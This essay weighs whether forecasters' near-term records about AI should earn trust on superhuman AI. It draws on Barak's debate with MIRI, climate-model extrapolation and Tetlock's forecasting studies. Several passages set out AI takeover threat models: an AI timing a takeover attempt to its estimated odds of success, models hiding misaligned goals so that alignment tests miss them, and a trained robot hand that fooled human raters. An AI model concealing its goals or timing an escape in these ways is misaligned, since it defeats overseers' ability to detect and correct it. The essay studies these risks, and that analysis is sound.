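Another commenter gave a model of how steady growth in an AI's capability can lead to a sudden change in its behaviour. Suppose that an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and that it will try only when the chance reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days and tries on day 23. A careful company might trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. It would then try on day 18, when its chance is 18%, and the company would probably stop it and learn something. But if the AI waits for a 99% chance, the same trick provokes an attempt that is 94% likely to succeed. The company doesn't know the threshold, and it may not be able to tell what the AI believes about its chances.

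Barak objected that the model treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. In reality, he said, there would be many copies from several companies, and people would catch some of them trying to escape. How much people could learn from those depends on whether they resemble the ones nobody catches. One participant described a case in which they don't, where AIs above some capability level X can reliably hide their intentions but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, which, unlike the dangerous ones, are bad at hiding. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest problems to study, but thinks current and upcoming models can teach researchers something useful about it.

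The speed of progress also matters. Barak notes that the length of tasks AI can complete has roughly quadrupled every year, which leaves time to study each generation. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same quadrupling would take about five weeks. One participant agreed with Barak that progress would be continuous, but expected it to be too fast for one AI to seize its company's datacentre and get caught before another succeeded permanently.

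### Curves that agree and then part

Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, posted on his blog Windows on Theory in March 2026, presents his view in graphs drawn from intuition instead of data. In his view, capabilities are rising exponentially, and alignment is improving too, but too slowly for the growing stakes. Models show no very significant scheming, so developers can use them to monitor other models, even though models have arguably outgrown reliable human supervision. He sees no sign that society is getting ready.

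After readers objected, Barak drew four more graphs of how alignment might continue as capability grows. In the one he favours, tests are somewhat wrong about how aligned models are, but the error stays within limits. Another shows a worse outcome, which he considers possible and says people must keep watching for. The other two show what his critics fear. In one, future models start to pursue long-term goals of their own and are clever enough to hide it. In the other, models already do this.

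The graph Barak favours and the one where future models turn deceptive both fit everything observed so far. Barak thinks the amount of misalignment that tests miss stays small at every level of capability. His critics think it stays small up to the level where models learn to hide their misalignment, and then grows. Observations made below that level are equally likely under both views (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they can't favour one over the other. Ordinary tests above that level wouldn't help much either, because models that hide their misalignment well would pass them.

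One can always draw a curve that fits the data and then bends, so the existence of the second curve is no reason to give it much weight. People usually ignore such curves when they extrapolate because they know of nothing that would cause the bend. With AI there is a possible cause, because a model with dangerous goals would benefit from hiding them and could do so more easily as it became more capable. The fear that today's models are already hiding such goals is harder to defend. Barak's point about concealment is evidence against it, because these models would have to deceive people flawlessly while making visible mistakes at many other things.

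One of Barak's critics compared alignment tests to a set of scales from the 1600s. Suppose that everyone will die if an iron atom weighs more than 10⁻²³ grams. Somebody weighs the smallest scrap of iron they can shave off, and the scales read zero. This doesn't show that the atom is under the limit, because the scales can't detect weights that small. An iron atom in fact weighs about nine times the limit. To trust the reading, people would need to know the smallest weight the scales can detect. Researchers could check their alignment tests in a similar way, by deliberately creating models that scheme and counting how many the tests catch. But these models could be no more capable than the ones researchers already know how to build.

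### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists in many fields study one thing to learn about another that they can't examine directly. Toxicologists can't give people a suspected poison to see whether it causes cancer, so they give it to rats. The results apply to people only if rats resemble people in the ways that matter. To establish that, it seems they would have to know how the poison acts in people, and then they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

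Steel thinks scientists can sometimes break out of it, and his main example is aflatoxins. These compounds cause cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists had to work out which animal humans resemble more. They traced the steps by which aflatoxins cause cancer and compared the species at the points where they were most likely to differ. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. Toxicologists could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model for humans without knowing everything that happens in a human body.

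This method can fail when the steps are less well understood than people think, as Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) show in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had set off a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. The method can also fail when patients differ from those in the trials. Benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but then killed a significant number of elderly patients.

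In the AI debate, current models correspond to the rats and superhuman AI to the patient. The aflatoxin researchers could study human cells, but nobody has a sample of superhuman AI. A scheming model would also try to hide its goals, a problem with no parallel in the rat studies. Steel discusses another difficulty: an intervention can change the system it was based on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, which at first helped both poor labourers and landowners. But the faster harvests made it worthwhile for landowners to rent machines, and labourers earned less. Training may likewise change what researchers are trying to measure. If developers keep training away the misbehaviour they can see, the model may misbehave less, or it may misbehave where they aren't looking.

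Outsiders face a circular problem when deciding whether to trust a forecaster about superhuman AI. To know that someone who was right about the AI of 2030 will also be right about superhuman AI, they would need to know how the two resemble each other. If they knew that much about superhuman AI, they would have little need for the forecaster.

### How climate scientists manage

Climate scientists have to trust models under conditions in which no one has tested them. Weather forecasters can check their skill repeatedly, as Knutti et al. (2017) note, but climate scientists can't do this for projections of the coming century. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, explains that no observed period had changes in greenhouse gases and other influences exactly like those expected in the 21st century.

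Early climate models projected warming well. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, takes this as a sign that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons", though it attributes the success of the most accurate early projection, from 1972, partly to luck. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025), models based on physics also predicted that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the planet, decades before anyone observed it.

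But climate scientists don't simply trust whichever model best fits the present. Slides by Knutti report that a model's present-day temperature correlates little with the warming it projects. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports that some researchers object even to weighting models by past performance when future conditions will be very different. They argue that all the models differ fundamentally from the real climate and share the same limitations. Some weighting methods have done well in tests that treat one model's output as the real climate, but because the models share limitations, these tests justify only limited confidence. Forecasters who share assumptions about AI may have the same problem.

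Some recent climate models show that a model can perform well and its successor can still go wrong. A climate model's sensitivity is how much its simulated world eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. About 30% of the models in one recent generation were more sensitive than any in the generation before, according to Schmidt and Hausfather in *Hot models and assessed warming*. One of them, CESM2, has a sensitivity of 5.3°C. UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* explains that researchers used CESM2 to simulate the Early Eocene, a very hot period about fifty million years ago, and concluded that its sensitivity was probably too high. Its predecessor, with a sensitivity of 4.2°C, had simulated the same period remarkably well. The IPCC has since stopped treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. It used evidence from ancient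 climates, measurements of air and ocean temperatures, and models of the physical processes, according to Lange (2022) in *Too Hot To Be True*.

Climate scientists can extrapolate in large part because the physics stays the same. Carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths in a warm century as in a cool one, and energy is conserved in both. Machine-learning emulators, which learn to imitate climate simulations from their output, show how extrapolation can fail when a model hasn't learned the physics well. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) reports on 336 trained models in 1,008 tests on unfamiliar data. Errors grew as the test data became less like the training data, whatever the region, season or type of model. The paper concludes that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. Ordinary tests may not reveal this weakness. *Assessing the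 Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that many emulators learn from simulations that may already contain the future conditions they are meant to predict. Its remedy is to train them only on 1850 to 2014 and test them on later years.

Models based on good physics can still get things wrong. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well climate models predicted the changes now visible. According to *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary of that review, the models captured rising temperatures and heavier downpours but often misrepresent long-term patterns in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean.

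### What could do the work of physics

A forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores is in much the same position as an emulator. To do better, AI researchers would need a regularity they have good reason to expect in both weak and strong systems.

If researchers understood what happens inside models well enough to read their goals directly, they wouldn't have to infer those goals from behaviour that the models might be faking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in principle but think the science is nowhere near ready. One of Barak's commenters, asked what evidence would change their expectations, suggested a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small. That model is tiny and dates from 2019, which suggests the commenter thinks such a science is far away.

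The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how developers could instead replace the large jump with many small ones, so that no step needs much extrapolation. They would first train an AI they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year, then ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. No AI would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself, and the effort put into oversight would grow along with the AI being overseen.

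The weak point is that errors may build up. If each handover has an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that alignment survives fifty handovers is only about 61%. At 99.9% each, it is about 95%. The essay's answer is that errors might shrink, because an AI that mostly follows instructions can follow an instruction to build a successor that follows them better. Commenters replied that this assumes the overseer can recognise a better successor, which is the hard part. One recalled a simulated robot hand, trained on human ratings, that learned to position itself so that it only looked to the raters as if it were holding a ball. An AI might similarly learn to produce alignment plans that look convincing but are wrong.

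Climate scientists also have the Eocene, a real case of the conditions they care about. The closest equivalent in the AI debate is human evolution, which produced intelligent creatures who left the conditions that shaped them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite contraception as evidence that people no longer pursue what evolution selected for. The essay answers that most people still want children, and usually their own. Both sides can find support in this single case.

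### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people need a good record on near-term AI to predict the outcome of superintelligence. They compare their forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt, or that someone who buys a lottery ticket won't win. In both cases, a person can be sure of the outcome while knowing almost nothing about how it will come about.

The lottery prediction is safe because nearly all the possible results are losing ones and the draw doesn't favour any of them. The corresponding argument about AI is that a superintelligence could pursue a huge number of different goals, very few of which are compatible with human survival. But developers train AI to favour some results over others. Counting the possibilities gives the right odds only if that training has largely stopped influencing what the AI pursues by the time it can overpower humans. The two sides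 already disagree about whether that will happen, so the lottery comparison can't settle their dispute.

The ice cube, by contrast, melts because heat flows into it from a warm room, however its molecules are arranged. A comparable argument about AI would have to identify something that pushes almost any sufficiently capable AI in the same direction. One commenter on the essay proposes that whatever makes an AI good at pursuing goals also makes it resist correction. As an analogy, the commenter asks for the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139. Someone who doesn't see how to work it out might give each digit a one in ten chance, but the last digit must be 0 because one of the numbers is 10. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found similar, though less clear-cut, reasoning about AI. But many people who have studied the argument about AI still reject it, whereas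 anyone who follows the argument about 139! agrees with it at once. The essay concludes that the arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover between 10% and 90%.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. Climate models, for example, predict global warming better than patterns in particular oceans. If the fate of humanity under superhuman AI is like that, it changes what a near-term record can show. Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2015), in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions*, propose using a record on one type of problem to set a limit for another. This requires judging only whether the new problem is harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose a forecaster has been right about 60% of near-term questions. Their chance of being right about superhuman AI is at most 60% if it is harder to predict than those questions, and at least 60% if it is easier.

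For people who think the outcome of superhuman AI is harder to predict than the path to it, near-term misses are informative, because a forecaster who does poorly on the path should do no better on the outcome. Even a perfect near-term record wouldn't guarantee being right about the outcome. For people who think the outcome is easier to predict, near-term hits are informative, because a forecaster who does well on the path should do at least as well on the outcome, though one with a poor record could still be right about it. Otto and colleagues warn that a problem may be harder in some respects and easier in others, which makes it difficult to justify calling it harder or easier overall. The outcome of superhuman AI seems to be such a problem, because it is a simpler question than the date of a breakthrough but nobody has seen an example.

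Someone may also think that the outcome of superhuman AI follows from reasoning that doesn't depend on dates or benchmarks. If so, neither correct nor wrong predictions about dates and benchmarks should matter. A person who excuses their wrong predictions because the path is unpredictable can't also claim credit for the correct ones.

Some mistakes about near-term AI would still count against a forecast of how superhuman AI will turn out. Someone who predicts that an ice cube will melt can be wrong about the shape of the puddle and still be right about the melting, but not if they are wrong about the temperature of the room. For AI, the comparable mistake would be about how training shapes what a model pursues.

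### Where the superhuman regime begins

In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. AI now exceeds every human in parts of mathematics. If the superhuman regime began when AI first beat everyone at an important skill, it would already be here.

This fits Barak's expectation that skills will become superhuman one at a time. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, because they define "After" by whether AI could defeat humanity, and proving theorems doesn't give an AI the means to do that. AI's work in mathematics is also unusually easy to supervise, because mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. People can't check in this way whether a plan for aligning a more powerful AI will work, so good oversight of AI in mathematics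 is weak evidence that people could oversee AI's alignment research.

The point at which AI could win also depends on its opponents. An AI that could have broken into most of the world's computers in 2020 may fail against defenders who use AI of similar strength. Barak treats takeover as depending on several abilities, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, which will mature at different times. One commenter on his essay expects a period when experts can't say whether the leading models would succeed if they tried to take over, and disagree widely about the odds.

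During such a period, a model's behaviour would depend on how it estimated its chances of winning. A dangerous model that overestimated them might act too early and so warn people. If it underestimated them, it might keep behaving well after it could win, and its developers would take this as further evidence that their methods worked.

Mathematics allows one direct test of whether forecasting skill lasts once AI surpasses human ability. Someone could identify the people who best predicted AI's progress in mathematics while it was still weaker than professionals, then check how well they predicted its progress after that. If their advantage disappeared once AI surpassed professionals, it would be hard to trust such records anywhere in the superhuman regime. If it lasted, outsiders would have better reason to trust these people's predictions of AI's capabilities, though not of what it will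 try to do.

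## Studies of where expert skill stops and how it fades with time

Nobody can yet measure *t*, the chance that a near-term forecaster's skill applies to superhuman AI. But researchers have measured how far skill carries over in other fields, from one task to another and from forecasts of the next few years to forecasts of the next 25. The results vary a great deal by subject, and the reasons give some idea of what to expect for AI.

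### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how people's intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often remarkably good. They set out to write about their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they say that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning observable signs that are reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

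Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. They had learned to recognise early signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. A stock trader may practise for just as long without gaining such skill. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so there is little to learn.

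A cue can be valid even if the outcome remains uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets are favourable. Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked" environments. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

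Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he knew each candidate well enough to predict their performance. He still felt this way after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

### Fractionated expertise

The two conditions can hold for one part of a job and fail for another. James Shanteau reviewed studies of many professions and found expertise among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be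 much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

Kahneman was most interested in people who use knowledge gained for one purpose to answer a different question. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Analysts, psychotherapists and intelligence officers may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which gives them good reason to be confident about those. Feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous, so they can be just as confident about long-term questions without ever finding out that their confidence is misplaced. Observers also have trouble telling where the skill ends.

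Klein was more interested in experts who do one task for years and then meet an unfamiliar case, such as firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. Real experts often notice that something is abnormal. In professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, they also tend to refuse questions outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, will send a client to someone who knows the material better.

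### The two conditions and superhuman AI

Someone who forecasts AI benchmarks can meet both conditions, because progress has followed fairly steady trends and new results arrive often. A researcher who trains models can also find out quickly whether a change made the models follow instructions better. Either may develop real skill.

Nobody can meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, the chance to learn from practice, for superhuman AI, because there are no past cases to practise on. Even twenty years of thinking about the subject is not practice in their sense. The rival camps disagree about the first condition, that useful cues exist. Barak thinks current models offer such cues, and MIRI's researchers doubt it. But even if Barak is right, nobody has yet had the chance to learn which cues matter. Yudkowsky's intuition that alignment will fail and LeCun's intuition that people will manage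 are therefore equally untrained.

Alignment researchers may be in the same position as the typhoid physician if their training teaches models to hide misbehaviour and they take the clean test results that follow as confirmation that the training worked.

Klein's example of engineers suggests that outsiders should look for forecasters who say where their knowledge stops, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Stating those limits is a reason to trust their forecasts more, but it is no evidence that superhuman AI would be safe.

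Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. People can also reason their way to a conclusion, as engineers do when they calculate what load a new kind of bridge will bear before anyone has built one. Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explicit argument, as do many of their critics, so the lack of feedback doesn't by itself discredit either side.

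However, it is hard to keep intuition out of a long argument. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky began a study in which they asked statisticians, including two textbook authors, what sample sizes they would choose for various experiments. The statisticians knew rules that would have given them the answer, but they relied on intuition and chose badly. Most steps in the argument about AI have no such rules. Someone who gives a 90% probability that training will fail to instil the intended goals usually bases that number on a sense of what is plausible, which no feedback has ever corrected.

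An author's good record adds little to an argument if every step is explicit and easy for outsiders to check. The record matters for steps that depend on the author's feel for the subject, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to those steps.

Outsiders might prefer to trust a formula over anyone's judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing the two, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and professionals in 8, with no difference in the rest. When cues are weak, formulas benefit a lot from their consistency. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2026) finds that simple statistical models of economic variables are reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. But a formula needs both a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A trend line through benchmark scores can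 meet those requirements for a few years at a time, but a formula for superhuman AI can't.

### Why old forecasts rarely help

People made plenty of long-range forecasts decades ago, so it should be possible to see how they turned out. Luke Muehlhauser tried to do this for a grantmaking foundation and found that he could learn little of value, as he explains in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

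Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether that includes a machine that only does well on IQ tests or only beats people at chess. Others were precise, but nobody published the figure needed to check them. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

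Even when people can mark a forecast right or wrong, the result may reveal little about the forecaster's skill. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. It is usually unclear what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted, so readers can't tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. Few forecasters had reason to expect anyone to check their accuracy. Muehlhauser also doubted that old forecasts resembled the ones his foundation needed to make.

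He commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems, but it had others. The scorers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The scorers marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Anyone who credits or blames people for what they wrote about AI twenty years ago faces similar difficulties.

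### Tetlock's first results

Muehlhauser thought two projects led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. Tetlock reported the first in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he recruited some 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. For each question, they gave probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Each person answered questions about countries both inside and outside their own field.

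Expertise in a field hardly improved forecasts about it. According to the book's figures, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts had a slight edge over people forecasting outside their field on short-term questions (one or two years) and none on long-term ones (mostly three to five). In the short term, both groups' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, but experts' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 14% for the others. In the long term, experts' probabilities were off by about 16 points and the others' by about 14, and both groups' forecasts captured about 13% of the variation.

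Kahneman and Klein concluded from this work that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They argued that no one could have foreseen the 20th century, because it would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The figures don't support so strong a claim. Accuracy fell only a little between the short and the long term, as Muehlhauser noticed, and hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when the book came out. The non-experts were also highly educated people with expertise in other fields, so the results don't show that just anyone would have done as well as the experts.

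### Forecasts 25 years later

By 2022, the outcomes of Tetlock's 25-year questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders were known. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored judgements that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked professionally on the subject, which gave 15 specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons and nine on borders.

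The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score a forecaster would get by giving every case the same probability, equal to how often changes happened. This standard is demanding because nobody knew those frequencies in advance.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: generalists | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
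|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting nuclear proliferation. When a country did become a declared nuclear power within 25 years, specialists had given this an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. When a country did not, the averages were 9% and 13%, so the specialists weren't simply giving every country a high probability. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any forecast length, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

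*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues, used a different measure: how well forecasts separate the cases that happened from those that didn't, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Long-term political forecasting is evidently possible for some questions, and people who did well at five years kept most of their advantage at 25.

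The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular but not obvious. Building a bomb takes particular materials and skills, and specialists know how hard they are to get. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast argues that newspaper readers miss these technical details and overestimate how easily a country can build one. But borders change for many different local reasons, and nobody is an expert on all of them.

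Etel Solingen, another political scientist, has a different explanation. She thinks the generalists relied too much on a theory, held by many scholars at the time, that states in a dangerous world would want their own nuclear deterrent. This theory implies that the bomb should have spread far beyond the nine states that now have it. The generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and Taiwan 7%, while the specialists gave 6% and 1%. In Solingen's view, good forecasters also considered what held states back, such as domestic politics and sanctions.

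The argument that almost any sufficiently capable AI would seek power is similar, since it also predicts the behaviour of many different actors from a shared incentive. If Solingen is right, such an incentive can be real and still lead forecasters to overpredict the behaviour. But the specialists knew from experience what restrained states, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what, if anything, would restrain a superhuman AI.

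The proliferation result is also less solid than the study's decades-long span might suggest. It depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because no others changed status. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of question and time span as separate observations, although the same countries recur throughout. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to round their answers to the nearest tenth, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that critics can call the questions easy and the period calm.

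For superhuman AI, the most important limit is that the underlying conditions didn't change. A country that wanted a bomb in 2022 needed much the same materials, and faced much the same pressures, as one that wanted a bomb in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues extended their curves to 100 years and found that proliferation specialists would still beat someone who answers 50% to everything. This assumes that accuracy keeps declining at the same rate, which would be doubtful if the conditions changed.

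### From proliferation to nuclear war

Participants in the 1997 study also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This part of the study is closer to the question about AI because it let Tetlock and colleagues ask whether people who did well on questions that are now resolved deserve more trust about a catastrophe that may still happen.

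The proliferation specialists gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. This is only weak evidence in their favour because, going by the averages, they gave 25 years without nuclear war a probability of 0.89 and the others gave it 0.82, a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. The two groups hardly differed over longer periods, at 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100, so trusting the specialists over the others would barely change an outsider's estimate for 2097.

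If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score on this question, 0.85 compared with 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will lose their lead after an unexpected disaster if they were more dismissive of it than others. The same applies to people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Their record improves slightly each year without one, but a catastrophe would ruin it at once.

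People's forecasts about proliferation also had almost no connection with their forecasts about war, with correlations ranging from −0.07 to 0.15. Forecasts of war correlated much more strongly with the belief that nuclear deterrence is fragile (0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred), but that belief had no correlation with forecasts of proliferation. With only 34 people these figures are rough, but they suggest that participants based their forecasts of war on a general outlook that the proliferation questions didn't test. If AI forecasters do the same, their record on benchmarks and dates doesn't measure the thinking behind their estimates of extinction.

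Another difficulty, Poast notes, is that good theories make conditional predictions. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the forecast was never tested. Poast calls it "actually quite accurate", which seems too generous. MIRI's conditional forecast about superintelligence could also go untested.

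### Whether good judgement is general

A forecaster who lacks relevant knowledge may still have good judgement that applies to almost any subject. Tetlock's second project, a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, was well suited to detecting such judgement because its questions covered too many subjects for anyone to be an expert in all of them. Each year the organisers named the top 2% of participants superforecasters. Superforecasters became more accurate in later years, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

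Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters were also better at other tasks. Two online surveys compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters from the tournaments and with undergraduates. In one task, participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible". Other tasks tested reasoning about probability. In one, participants had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive screening result has breast cancer, given that 1% of the women screened have it and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, and 40% of superforecasters got it right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates.

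Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. Across all participants, correlations between skills were positive but small, from 0.08 to 0.39. A combined score distinguished superforecasters from everyone else fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 in the two surveys. Mellers and colleagues conclude that good judgement may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

Their evidence supports a more modest conclusion. The superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so part of the gap may come from practice. Most superforecasters still got the cancer problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everybody else's. The tasks were also short exercises, and most had a known right answer. Someone who is good at them will probably avoid contradictions and state sensible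 probabilities about AI, but won't necessarily know how training shapes a model's goals.

Other evidence suggests that general skill lasts for some time. In Tetlock's 2005 study, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and outside their own field, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. Superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before, at a distance where ordinary forecasters did little better than chance. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but most of the questions ran for only one to six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 near-term questions about threats to humanity.

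### How much skill might reach superhuman AI

Tetlock and colleagues describe an argument for giving good forecasters at least some weight on distant questions. Giving them none would require certainty that an abrupt change had made the past completely uninformative. That means setting *t* to exactly zero, and nobody knows enough about superhuman AI to justify that. Proliferation specialists kept their advantage for 25 years, and superforecasters did well on tasks unrelated to geopolitics.

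These successes fall well short of what an outsider needs. The 25-year question about proliferation differed from the five-year question only in its date. Moving from benchmark scores to extinction changes the question as well as the date, and may also change the regime. None of these studies found skill that survived all three changes. The nearest comparison, between proliferation and nuclear war, showed hardly any connection even between people's forecasts on the two questions. We can't calculate *t* from these studies, but for someone who has been right only about capabilities and dates, around 0.1 seems more reasonable than 0.5. With a *t* of 0.1, hearing that person predict catastrophe would raise an outsider's estimate of its probability from 20% to about 22%.

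Skill at ordinary forecasting might even be a handicap when outcomes are extreme. Tetlock and colleagues wonder whether top forecasters have adapted to a world of routine outcomes. People tend to overestimate the chance of change, so a forecaster who usually bets on the status quo will do well in most tournaments, but would do badly if AI brought a real break with the past. This is only a hypothesis so far, but it is a reason not to assume that the forecasters on the sceptics' side are safer guides because they have better scores.

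The case for a higher *t* is strongest when a forecaster has correctly predicted how training changes what models pursue, using the same reasoning that leads to their view of superhuman AI. Such a forecaster would be more like the proliferation specialists, who knew what caused the events they were predicting. This applies equally to a pessimist who foresaw a particular kind of deception and to an optimist who foresaw that a particular technique would prevent it. Because expertise is often fractionated, outsiders should score these predictions separately from those about benchmarks and dates. Averaging the two together could make someone who is only good at extending trends look like an authority on alignment.

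## Forecasting tournaments that compare short-run accuracy with views on extinction risk

One tournament collected short-run forecasts and extinction estimates from the same people. So far, the participants with the most accurate short-run forecasts haven't had distinctive views about extinction. This evidence is limited, because few questions have resolved and most of those weren't about AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

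From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen to the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Participants argued about their forecasts, and the institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuading others.

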